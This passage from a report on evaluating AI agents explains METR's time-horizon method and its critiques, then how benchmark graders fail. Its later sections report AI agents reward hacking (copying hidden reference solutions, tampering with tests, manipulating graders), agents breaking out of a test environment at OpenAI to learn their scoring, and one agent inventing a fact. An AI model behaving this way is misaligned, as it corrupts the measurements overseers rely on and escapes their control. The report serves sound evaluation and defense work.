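METR starts by paying people to do the tasks, usually with the same instructions and tools as the agents. They range from a few seconds to many hours, as these examples from Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, show:

| Task | Human time |
|---|---|
| Pick the shell script from four file names | 3 seconds |
| Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia | 1 minute |
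| Fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation | 9 minutes |
| Work out a data conversion from examples and write a script for it | 56 minutes |
| Make a program for testing stock trades run 30 times faster on a graphics chip | 8 hours |

David Rein, a METR researcher interviewed in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), points out that someone picked at random wouldn't give a useful time for a task, because that person would never do such work. METR instead recruits mainly through its staff's professional contacts. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), candidates need a degree from a top-100 university or more than three years of relevant experience, and they must pass a test in their field. They earn $50 to $100 an hour, plus bonuses for succeeding and for being the fastest.

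The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times people took in successful attempts, which is the *n*th root of the product of *n* times. One very slow person affects this less than an ordinary average. If three people take one, two and eight hours, the geometric mean is about 2.5 hours and the ordinary average is about 3.7.

Task length is based only on successful human attempts, although failures are common. Kwa and colleagues used 558 human attempts at tasks that take a minute or more, and only 286 succeeded. So an agent that succeeds half the time isn't necessarily less reliable than the professionals METR hired.

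METR uses an expert's estimate for tasks that have no usable human time, perhaps because too few people succeeded. According to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), these make up 29% of the 228 tasks in METR's January 2026 suite.

Timing only people who know the field leaves out much of what makes a task hard. Daniel Filan, the interviewer in the AXRP episode, compared multiplying two-digit numbers by hand with solving a simple differential equation. Someone who knows how can do either in a couple of minutes, but far fewer people know how to solve the equation. Rein replied that METR wants to factor out expertise. Models can solve olympiad problems that hardly anyone can, yet they have struggled with chores such as booking a flight. METR intends length to capture something closer to the number of actions a task requires.

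### From trials to a curve

METR then chooses a harness for the agent and fixes any spurious failures on a small set of practice tasks. The agent gets six separate trials at each task in the main suite (the 2025 paper used eight). Each trial must count as a pass or a fail, so tasks with a numerical score need a threshold. For RE-Bench's research engineering tasks, the threshold is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours.

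Similar tasks form families, and a large family could dominate the result. METR therefore divides each task's weight by the square root of the size of its family, so nine variants of one task together count as much as three unrelated tasks.

Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, which starts near 100% for very short tasks and falls towards zero for very long ones:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log2 h − log2 t)))

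Here *p(t)* is the predicted chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, *h* is the 50% horizon, and *β* sets how steeply the curve falls. The base-2 logarithm counts doublings, so *t* and *h* affect the prediction only through the number of doublings between them. When *t* equals *h*, the difference is zero and the predicted chance is one half.

To find the 80% horizon, one sets *p(t)* to 0.8 and solves for *t*:

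log2 h − log2 t = ln(0.8 / 0.2) / β ≈ 1.386 / β

Take an invented agent with *h* = 8 hours and *β* = 0.6. Then 1.386 / 0.6 is 2.31 doublings, and halving eight hours 2.31 times gives about 1.6 hours. The whole curve looks like this:

| Human time | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 92% |
| 1 hour | 86% |
| 1.6 hours | 80% |
| 4 hours | 65% |
| 8 hours | 50% |
| 16 hours | 35% |
| 40 hours | 20% |

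This agent's success rate falls gradually as tasks get longer, from six in seven on tasks that take a person an hour to one in five on tasks that take a full week.

Someone who wants to delegate work will probably care more about the 80% horizon, which can differ a lot between agents with the same 50% horizon. If *β* were 0.3 instead of 0.6, the 50% horizon would still be eight hours, but the 80% horizon would drop to about 20 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to a *β* between about 0.54 and 0.69.

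METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. For the hypothetical agent, it would be about two and a half minutes, so measuring it would take many very short tasks, and a few broken ones could ruin the estimate.

The logistic curve is a convenient choice, not a theory of how agents fail. Another reasonable assumption is that an agent has the same chance of going wrong in each minute's worth of human work. Its success rate would then halve each time the task length increased by the 50% horizon. An agent with a 50% horizon of eight hours would have an 80% horizon of 2.6 hours, compared with 1.6 hours under the logistic curve. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) fitted both curves to results on mathematical programming puzzles. The two fits gave nearly the same ranking of models and horizons of similar size. The paper treats such horizons as summaries of one benchmark,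 not as fixed properties of a model.

### What an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean

An eight-hour horizon means the agent is expected to succeed at 50% of tasks that take a person eight hours, however long the agent itself runs. The 50% is an average, and the agent's chance of success varies between tasks of the same length. In METR's example, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes at the time. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across METR's data. All of an agent's trials at a task had the same outcome in 83% of cases, whereas about 60% would be expected if the chance of success depended only on the task's length. An agent that fails a task is therefore less likely to succeed on another try than the 50% average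 would imply.

A horizon measured on METR's tasks doesn't apply to all work of the same length. Those tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours on METR's suite, but its successor Opus 4.8 completed only a fifth of the desktop tasks in OSWorld 2.0, which take a person a median of 1.6 hours. The strict grading in OSWorld 2.0 explains some of that gap.

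Even in software, METR's task times come from contractors who had never seen the project before. Kwa and colleagues found that, on issues from METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. If that ratio held for a task rated at eight hours, someone familiar with the project would need between about half an hour and an hour and a half. The agents' success rates on these issues were consistent with the contractors' times, not the maintainers'.

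Most of METR's tasks are also tidier than real work. METR scored them on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or an environment that changes during the task. The average score was 3.2 out of 16, and no task scored above 8. Agents did worse on the messier tasks than on tidy ones of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on both.

### From two seconds to a working week

Kwa and colleagues published the first version of the time horizon in March 2025. They tested models going back to GPT-2, which could handle little more than the multiple-choice questions and had a horizon of two seconds. OpenAI's o3, in early 2025, had a horizon of about 110 minutes. Over this period, the horizon doubled every 207 days on average, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days.

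Part of this rise came from agents getting better at not repeating failed actions. In a sample of failed runs that Kwa and colleagues read, 12 of the 31 by a 2023 version of GPT-4 failed because the agent kept repeating an action that didn't work, compared with 2 of the 32 by o1, a later model. Half of o1's failures came from giving up too early, though it was failing at harder tasks.

In January 2026, METR expanded the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and switched to different software for running them. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* reports 73 tasks added, 15 removed and 53 revised, some of which had been confusing or easy to cheat on. The number of tasks rated at eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of the 31.

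The revision lowered the horizons of older models and raised those of newer ones. GPT-4's fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214. As a result, recent progress looked faster:

| Period | Doubling time, old suite | Doubling time, new suite |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The figures in the first row had to agree closely because METR reused its old results for models from before 2023. METR attributes the rest of the change mainly to a slightly different spread of difficulty in the new tasks.

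Agents soon outgrew this suite too. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) explains that the suite had only 19 software engineering tasks estimated to take more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once. Estimating the task length at which an agent fails half the time requires enough tasks that it fails. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable on this suite. In June, METR (2026) reported a different problem with GPT-5.6 Sol, whose estimated horizon depended heavily on how METR treated suspected cheating.

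METR addressed the shortage of long tasks on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update added tasks that take people far longer than those in the original suite. It also added open-ended tasks that require judgment, on which the models still performed worse than people. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) cites a report in The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about one working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

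A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, which lies between the January figures for the periods since 2023 and since 2024, so it looks like a continuation of the recent pace rather than a new acceleration. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the original chart's doubling time as four months, but the 2025 paper's main figure was about seven months. Comparing 3.6 months with four therefore understates how much the trend has sped up since that paper.

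The faster pace has also put agents ahead of most forecasts. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues extrapolated their trend to a one-month horizon, or 167 working hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. GPT-6 Astra's 40-hour horizon is only two doublings short of that, so at the current pace agents would reach one month by about mid-2027. In January 2026, Cotra, who has since joined METR, expected a 24-hour horizon by the end of the year, then in March guessed more than 100 hours. Astra's horizon is between those two figures.

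### Few tasks where they matter most

The January and November suites addressed an early criticism that a handful of tasks determined the most-watched results. *How to game the METR plot* (2025), a post by the LessWrong user shash42, pointed out that the leading models of 2025 had horizons between one and four hours, a range in which METR had only 14 tasks.

Failures on a few tasks can distort the estimate, as happened with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It solved about 60% of the tasks between one and two hours long, so one might expect a horizon of at least an hour and a half. But it solved none of the six or so tasks between two and four hours long, which pulled the whole curve down and reduced its horizon to 59 minutes. Most of those six tasks were cybersecurity contests, and the post suggests that Anthropic had avoided training the model on such material because it could be misused.

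Kwa and colleagues at METR accept that the suite was small, and their published intervals reflect this. Their main defense is that the same errors affect every agent. If the long tasks are unusually easy for AI, every agent's estimated horizon will be too high, but the growth from one agent to the next may still be about right. They are therefore more confident in the trend than in the horizon of any particular model.

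This defense works only if the tasks stay the same. When METR added or revised 126 of the suite's 228 tasks in January, the doubling time since 2023 fell by a fifth. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) notes that the two versions share 155 tasks and 1,707 runs, so they cannot independently confirm each other.

The post also suggested that the logistic curve produces an exponential trend almost automatically. Commenters answered this objection fairly well. A METR employee fitted a cruder curve and still got an exponential trend. Another reader dropped the curve and estimated success rates from tasks of nearly the same length, which widened the margins of error but gave a similar trend.

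### Training on similar tasks

A developer could also raise its model's horizon by training on the subjects the tasks cover. METR has published a description of each task in HCAST, the collection that supplies most of its tasks longer than a minute. Many of the tasks around two hours long are about cybersecurity or machine learning, and *How to game the METR plot* notes that a developer could easily buy or generate training material on these topics. Because there are few tasks of this length, one or two more successes would noticeably raise the horizon.

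For commercial reasons, AI companies train their models heavily to write software and do machine-learning research. METR's suite measures progress in these areas, which get the most attention, so its trend may be faster than the trend in most other work, even if no one is cheating.

Rein calls this a legitimate concern but gives reasons for the choice. METR needs to measure abilities in software, cybersecurity and AI research because it worries most about what AI could do in those fields. Programs can also check the results, which is hard to do for a short story. If the training methods are general, developers may be able to apply them to other fields later. Some of METR's tasks are also private, and it runs them only through services that keep no data, so a company would have to train on similar tasks rather than the same ones.

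Evidence from outside the suite is mixed. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, though with very different horizons. On SWE-bench Verified, horizons doubled about every 70 days, faster than on METR's tasks. But Nguyen and Fithian cite two studies, one on understanding videos and one on a broad range of office work, in which human time poorly predicted whether AI would succeed. A time horizon has little meaning if longer tasks aren't reliably harder for AI.

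### Whether every doubling is worth the same

On METR's chart, a rise from 3 to 30 minutes takes up as much space as one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Nguyen and Fithian tested whether these steps are really equal, using METR's results for 26 models. In their statistical model, each AI has an ability and each task has a difficulty, and the chance of success depends on the difference between the two. The difficulty comes partly from which AIs solved the task, so Nguyen and Fithian could compare it with the time the task takes a person.

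For most task lengths, difficulty for an AI rose steadily with human time, as METR's method assumes. Between two and 30 minutes, however, it barely rose, so a model that could do tasks of a few minutes needed only a small improvement to do 30-minute ones.

The curves that allow for this flat stretch predicted success better on tasks left out of the fitting. They beat the straight-line method on all 12 measures that Nguyen and Fithian tried. The estimates changed most for GPT-4-era models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of the new estimates for these models lie outside METR's original 95% intervals. For the strongest models, the old and new curves almost coincide. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

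Surprisingly, they found that METR's published horizons, once rescaled, match the abilities in their model almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than their own corrected horizons do. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of general ability on these tasks, even where its labels in minutes are inaccurate.

The finding could matter more for future suites, because nobody knows whether difficulty keeps rising steadily for tasks that take weeks. If difficulty levels off again over some range of task lengths, agents could move through that range quickly and appear to have made a breakthrough, while a steep rise in difficulty could hide real progress.

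A more basic objection is that the chart's exponential shape comes from measuring tasks in human time. *How to game the METR plot* reproduces the trend from each model's overall success rate, without data on which tasks the model solved. The METR employee's reply explains that the suite has roughly equal numbers of tasks at each doubling of length, so the horizon doubles at regular intervals if models solve just a few more tasks each month. From o3 to Claude Opus 4.5, the overall success rate rose from about 66% to 75%, while the horizon nearly tripled.

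*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that neither of these figures can show how much better the newer model is, because no measure of AI ability has units of equal size, as degrees of temperature do. That seems to be a sound objection to claims that AI has become "three times as capable". But the trend in horizons is still an empirical finding, since models could have stopped improving, or long tasks could have been no harder for them than short ones. And a manager deciding whether to give a model a two-hour job learns more from a horizon than from a success rate of 75% on an unfamiliar mix of tasks.

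### Errors in the human times

METR treats each task's human time as exact, although it often comes from a few people or an estimate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis in November with these uncertainties included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons were much less stable. A consistent error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a reported horizon of eight hours could actually be 3.5 or 18 hours.

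The formula shows why the trend survives. If every human time is too short by the same factor *c*, every horizon is too short by *c* as well:

(c × later horizon) / (c × earlier horizon) = later horizon / earlier horizon

The ratio between two models stays the same, and so does the time it takes to double.

Several known errors affect these times, some making them too short and others too long. A bonus for the fastest worker shortens them by encouraging people to hurry. Workers' unfamiliarity with the project makes them longer than an experienced employee's would be. Leaving out failed attempts probably makes them too short, since an attempt abandoned after ten hours is evidence that the task takes longer than the successful attempts suggest. When ErnestScribbler took failures into account, horizons rose by 28% to 47%. Rein says METR considered statistical methods for this, like those medical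 researchers use for patients who leave a trial early, but would need more people per task to use them well.

An error that changes with task length could distort the trend. For example, METR may have given its harder tasks to its best people. If so, the long tasks would look shorter than they are for a typical professional. The horizons of recent models would then be too low compared with those of older ones, and real progress would be faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this with the public data and has asked METR for more data.

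### Do month-long tasks exist?

Even perfect timing might not help with much longer tasks, because it isn't clear what makes a task long. METR counts only work that people can't simply split and do in parallel, and Cotra argues that this condition gets harder to meet as tasks grow. An hour of debugging has to stay with one person, since each step depends on what the last one revealed. A day's work on a small browser game can be split, though awkwardly. A month of work on an online shop is easy to divide, with one person building the checkout page and another the stock list. Cotra suggests that most projects of many months may be collections of tasks that each take a few weeks.

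If large projects can be divided into two-week tasks, an agent that reliably finished such tasks could work on projects of any size. Some copies would act as managers and divide up the work, while others would complete the parts and keep careful records. A six-month time horizon would then indicate little more about an agent's abilities than a two-week one.

Cotra doubts that this would work completely, because people on a large project benefit from an understanding of the whole that written tickets don't capture. Dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs that understanding might take two months. One of Cotra's colleagues at METR has instead proposed rating long tasks by how many days a large team would need. Adding people shortens work that can be divided but not work that has to happen in order, so the team's time would be closer to the length of the part that one agent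 has to do by itself.

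## How success is graded and how grading fails

Pass rates and time horizons both depend on verifiers, which sometimes pass trials in which the agent didn't do the task as intended, or fail good work. Researchers have found faults in about a third of the tasks in several popular benchmarks. Even a sound test may cover only part of what a user wants. Software maintainers who reviewed AI-written code that had passed its tests would have rejected about half of it.

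### Four ways to grade

| Method | What it can detect | Main cost | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests on the final state | Anything left on the machine | Writing and repairing tests for every task | Missing a requirement, or rejecting an unexpected but valid solution |
| Weighted checkpoints | Which parts of the job the agent finished | More tests, and deciding what each part is worth | Giving credit for parts that are useless without the rest |
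| A model as judge | Text, images and the record of the run | Model calls for every trial | Inconsistent verdicts |
| Human review | Almost anything an expert would notice | Hours of skilled work for every new agent | Disagreement between reviewers |

Tests for a task take a lot of work to write but almost none to run on another agent. A model can write them, but its tests are often too strict. In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) had a model write tests for 33 Terminal-Bench tasks without seeing the reference solutions. Those solutions were all correct, but the tests accepted only 45% of them.

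Checkpoints are often the same kind of test, so they can have the same gaps. In Agents' Last Exam, the grader for one task on processing customer transactions compares five totals but doesn't check which customer each transaction belongs to. An agent could assign every transaction to "unknown customer" and still get full marks.

A model can judge things that are hard to test, such as whether an email is polite, but it may not give the same verdict twice. MCP-Atlas, a tool-use benchmark, uses one model to judge all 500 of its tasks. When Zhang and colleagues gave this judge identical input twice, it changed its verdict on 72 tasks. It also rejected a correct paraphrase of the reference answer on 47 tasks. Its instructions allowed numbers to be up to 5% off, yet it rejected numbers 4% off on 100 tasks and accepted numbers 6% off on 40. A one-line program would apply the 5% limit correctly,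 so it makes sense to use a model only for the parts that need judgment.

Two graders with the same overall accuracy can also make different kinds of mistakes. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (2026) compares two model-based graders whose overall scores were too close to separate. Each time they graded the set, one wrongly marked about 45 more requirements as unmet than the other, so it would make agents look weaker than they are.

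Human reviewers can notice more, but they are slow and also make mistakes. For *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), an expert rechecked 30 runs from AgentRewardBench that human graders had marked as successes, and rejected eight. In one of these, the agent had to find a product whose picture was a desktop screenshot, but it chose one with a mobile screenshot. Reviewers can also catch the opposite error, where a successful run is graded as a failure. According to *FrontierPhysics* (2026), reviewers who reread 168 runs on physics research tasks found nine such cases.

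### How errors change a score

Suppose a verifier accepts 40 of 100 trials, for a reported pass rate of 40%. If 5% of the accepted trials are wrong passes, the agent really succeeded in 38 of them. If 10% of the 60 rejected trials are wrong failures, it also succeeded in six of those. The true pass rate is therefore 44%. In general:

true pass rate = r × (1 − a) + (1 − r) × b

Here *r* is the reported pass rate, *a* is the share of accepted trials that should have been rejected, and *b* is the share of rejected trials that should have been accepted.

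With the same two error rates, a reported score of 90% would correspond to a true score of 86.5%. The errors cancel out when *r* equals *b* / (*a* + *b*), which is two thirds in this example. Reported scores are too low below that point and too high above it. An agent with a reported score of 90% would therefore appear to lead one with a reported score of 40% by 50 points, although its true lead would be 42.5 points.

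Grading error rates differ between agents, so a whole leaderboard can't be corrected with a single rate of wrong passes and a single rate of wrong failures. For example, an agent that exploits weak tests has a higher share of wrong passes than one that doesn't.

### Weak tests

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) introduced the Agentic Benchmark Checklist in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*. It has two main standards. Task validity means that an agent can succeed if and only if it has the ability the task is meant to measure. Outcome validity means that a passing grade shows the agent did the task. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, seven had problems with task validity and seven with outcome validity.

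Some of these problems greatly inflated scores. In τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, some requests are impossible, such as changing a ticket that doesn't allow changes, and the agent is supposed to recognize this and refuse. But an agent that returned nothing also left the booking unchanged, so it passed 38% of the airline tasks, more than an agent based on GPT-4o. KernelBench, which tests code for graphics chips, overestimated correctness by 31 percentage points because its automatically generated test inputs missed too many cases. Zhu and colleagues used the checklist to improve CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, which reduced its overestimate by 33 points.

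Zhang and colleagues found that an agent that does nothing still earns full marks on 23 of 146 tasks in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. On another 33 tasks, the verifier rejected inaction, but it caught only about half of the attempts that skipped a step or had a slightly wrong value.

One test of DeepSWE, a programming benchmark, involved removing one piece at a time from a correct fix. On 36 of 106 tasks, at least one of the incomplete fixes still got full marks. An agent could therefore leave these tasks unfinished without losing credit.

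### Reward hacking

Weak tests can pass an agent that has made an honest mistake. In reward hacking, the agent passes without doing what the task was meant to require, for instance by copying a hidden answer or interfering with the grader.

Luo, Luu and colleagues at the data company Scale AI tried to separate reward hacking from other undeserved passes in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026). They had language models review 3,810 passing runs from five benchmarks. A run counted as reward hacking only if there was evidence that the agent had knowingly bypassed the task and had done something relevant to its grade. In one run that didn't qualify, an agent claimed that an article listed a certain artwork, although the page it had fetched contained only the introduction. The agent had invented a fact and the verifier missed it, but there was no evidence that the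 agent was trying to exploit the grader.

For each model, the table shows the share of passed tasks on which at least one passing run was confirmed as reward hacking.

| Model | SWE-Bench Pro | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 73% | 1.5% |
| Fable 5.1 | 11% | 3.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 68% | 12.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 0% |

On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, most cases involved a reference solution that the benchmark had left within the agent's reach. Such cases were less common with earlier models, at 24% for Opus 4.7 and 2% for GPT-5.1. Stronger models may simply have been better at finding the solutions.

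The sharp drop in cheating among the newest models is harder to explain. A model that stops cheating on a task may fail it, which removes the task from the count, but this accounts for only about 7 points of the drop from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1. The newer models may behave better, but some may also have had less access to the internet or to the project's history. Luo and colleagues didn't equalize this access, so they don't attribute the drop to better alignment.

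The same model can hack at very different rates on different benchmarks, as GPT-5.6 Sol does in the table. Luo and colleagues also cite a 2025 check of OpenAI's o3, which hacked in 30.4% of its runs on RE-Bench but only 0.7% on HCAST. One possible reason is that agents on RE-Bench can see how the benchmark calculates their score.

In July 2026, agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke out of their test environment, apparently to learn how the evaluation scored them, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

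### Published solutions

An agent may pass a task because its model was trained on a published solution, which researchers call contamination, or because the agent found one online during the trial. The work may be correct, but the pass doesn't show that the agent could have solved the task unaided.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash had all seen some of the benchmark's tasks. Each model could reproduce the original fix or details of the problem's wording for certain tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only the task's ID.

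Contamination is especially misleading when the tests are also too strict. In one task from Django, the web framework, the tests check for a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't explicitly require. GPT-5.2 recalled from Django's release notes that a later version had introduced this parameter. A model that wasn't trained on those notes could write a reasonable fix and still fail. On tasks like this, scores may rise only because newer models were trained on more of the answers.

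Looking up a solution during the trial seems to be rare on Terminal-Bench. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open-source models, describes a check of one model's 500 passing trials on version 2.1. In four, the agent had downloaded the benchmark's own solution, once after accidentally deleting the data it was supposed to recover. In two others, it had manipulated the grader. Counting all six as failures would lower the model's pass rate from 70.2% to 69.4%, a smaller change than the usual difference between two runs.

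### Good work that fails

Overly strict tests are a common reason that correct solutions fail. In one task from Pylint, a Python code checker, the agent has to make a diagram tool read type information. The tests import a function named `get_annotation`, but that name isn't in the task description. A correct solution that uses a different name fails before the tests check what it does.

Other tests check for work that the instruction never mentions. A fix in SymPy, a mathematics library, originally solved three problems with the same function. The benchmark describes only one of them but tests all three, so models often fix the described problem and still fail. OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of 138 tasks that o3 didn't consistently solve, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. The tests were too strict about details in 35.5% of the 138 tasks and checked for unmentioned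 features in 18.8%.

Unclear instructions can also lead a verifier to reject reasonable work. XLANG Lab found an OSWorld task that asked the agent to join two tables without saying what to do with the second header row. A careful person might keep it or drop it, so the repaired verifier has to accept every reasonable choice.

Sometimes the environment makes success impossible. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes an OSWorld task about the computer's battery percentage, on a virtual machine that had no battery. Of the 150 failed runs in that audit, 10.7% were good work that the grader had rejected, and another 4.7% came from broken tasks like this one. WebArena and AssistantBench both had an error rate of 21.7%. WebArena's graders rejected acceptable answers, while AssistantBench sent agents to search engines that no longer worked or that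 blocked them as bots. Crashes and tight resource limits can also cause undeserved failures, even when the task and tests are sound.

### Error rates in existing benchmarks

These audits counted different things, so the percentages show how common faults are but don't rank the benchmarks by quality.

| Benchmark | Audit | What the percentage counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | OpenAI | Flawed tasks among 138 that o3 often failed | 59% |
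| τ²-bench | Zhang and colleagues | Tasks whose checks miss some wrong runs | 39% |
| DeepSWE | Zhang and colleagues | Tasks that accept an incomplete fix | 34% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Zhang and colleagues | Tasks that accept wrong work or reject correct work | 33% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Buchanan and colleagues | Faulty tasks | 31% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Zhang and colleagues | Tasks, out of 33 tested, that accept a defective result | 18% |
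| OSWorld | Dong, Ma and colleagues | Wrong verdicts among 57 failed runs | 18% |

The figure for SWE-bench Verified is so high partly because OpenAI looked only at tasks that a model had trouble with. The 82 or so flawed tasks make up about 16% of the full benchmark, though the other tasks may have flaws too.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement and later retracted that advice. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. An automated review with a final human check found faults in 27.4% of the 731 public tasks, and a separate review by five engineers per task found faults in 34.1%.

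The best models had nevertheless reached 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro, up from 23.3% eight months earlier. If 30% of the tasks were impossible, no model could score much above 70%, so the models must have passed some of the broken ones. Tests that check too little, which the two reviews found in 4.1% and 9.4% of the tasks, explain part of this. Lucky guesses, remembered solutions and reward hacking could explain the rest.

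The audits disagree about whether wrong passes or wrong failures are more common, partly because they searched for faults in different ways. OpenAI started from tasks that a model kept failing, and Dong, Ma and colleagues sampled only failed runs, so both audits were likely to find wrong failures. Zhang and colleagues mostly built deliberately wrong solutions and checked whether verifiers accepted them, which finds wrong passes. In Agents' Last Exam, 158 suspected faults survived a second model's attempts to refute them. Of these, 91 made the grading too lenient and 29 made it too strict. By contrast, *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), which tests agents on reviving old software, reports 28 faults in its own verifiers, of which 24 caused wrong failures and two caused wrong passes.

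If a third of a benchmark's tasks are faulty, fewer than a third of its grades may be wrong, because an agent that does a job properly will pass even if the tests are weak. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, repairing the faulty tasks raised scores by at most 12 points and hardly changed the ranking. Reward hacking is a bigger threat to rankings because some models do it far more than others.

### Defenses

The most basic defense is to run the verifier outside the agent's environment, because the agent may be able to change tests that run where it worked. Zhang and colleagues cite an exploit that scored 100% on SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Bench Pro and Terminal-Bench this way without solving any tasks. Terminal-Bench has used a separate grading container since version 3.0, which protects the tests but can't stop an agent from looking up the answer.

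Before releasing a task, benchmark developers can also test it by telling an agent to cheat, as the Terminal-Bench team does. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) reports that three models told to cheat on 1,860 command-line tasks found a way on 22% of them. That figure measures how often cheating was possible, and agents not told to cheat may do so much less often, as the six cases in 500 from K2-Horizon suggest. Newer models may find ways to cheat that current models miss, so these tests need repeating.

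Closing one loophole in a task may leave another open. Luo and colleagues repaired a SWE-Bench Pro task so that an agent could no longer reach protected material through the project's history, and replaying the old run confirmed that this route was closed. But a readable copy of a hidden test remained elsewhere on the machine, and an agent found it in one of seven new runs. Luo and colleagues therefore recommend running fresh agents after every repair.

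Fresh runs also show whether a repaired task is still possible. In a task from Agents' Last Exam, three models had passed by downloading an existing description of a robot arm instead of working it out from the supplied files. After the repair blocked internet access, the same models made nine new attempts, and only one, by Fable 5, passed.

Terminal-Bench's numbering system allows for regrading stored outputs, which helps when, for example, a test rejected a valid file format. Regrading can't correct for an unclear instruction, because the agent might have produced different files if the instruction had been clear.

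METR also reviews runs for reward hacking. Language models, keyword searches and staff members flag suspicious runs, then several people check those runs and decide whether to change their scores. The review could miss well-hidden reward hacking because it covers only flagged runs.

Reviewers who detect cheating still have to decide how to count it. In its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. METR's standard rule counts cheating runs as failures, which gave the model a 50% time horizon of about 11.3 hours. Excluding those runs gave 71 hours, with a 95% interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, because several of the most informative long tasks then had no data. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours.

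METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The standard rule reasonably measures what the model achieved without cheating, but it may underestimate what the model could do, because an agent that cheated on a task might have been able to complete it honestly.

### Judging the work as a whole

A test can be correct and still check only part of the job. METR's *Research Update* (2025) compares test results with a review of the whole job. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in a basic harness, attempted 18 real issues from two large open-source projects that had taken the maintainers an average of 1.3 hours each. Its code passed the maintainers' tests in 38% of runs (±19 percentage points).

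METR staff then reviewed one run for each of 15 issues and asked whether the project could accept the code without substantial extra work. None of the 15 was acceptable, including the four that had passed every test. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and three had formatting or similar problems. One also had a fault in its core functionality that the maintainers' tests had missed.

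The reviewers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix the code that had passed, about a third of the time the original work took. The agent had done something useful, but a user couldn't have accepted its work without checking it. Four passing runs are too few for a reliable rate, and large projects like these have stricter standards than much everyday programming.

A larger study by METR (2026) addressed several of these weaknesses. Four maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 patches (proposed code changes) that five models had written for 95 issues. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had accepted years before. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch. On this second review, they approved only 68% of the human patches.

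METR adjusted for this by dividing each model's approval rate by 68%, so a raw rate of 34% becomes 50%. On average, approval rates were 35 points below the automated scores before the adjustment and 24 points below after it.

Maintainers rejected some patches over style or the project's coding standards, but they rejected others for breaking other code or not fixing the problem. The maintainers' standards can't explain the whole gap either. When METR instead counted every patch the maintainers considered more than 80% of the way to acceptance, the models' scores were still only about half as high as under the automated tests.

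The gap may also have widened over time. Approval rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but this difference mostly disappears if one compares only the best model available at each date. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the size of the gap for current models is unknown. The agents had just one attempt, whereas a human contributor can revise a patch after review. METR thinks better prompts or a round of feedback might fix many of the problems.

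## How benchmark results compare with delegated work

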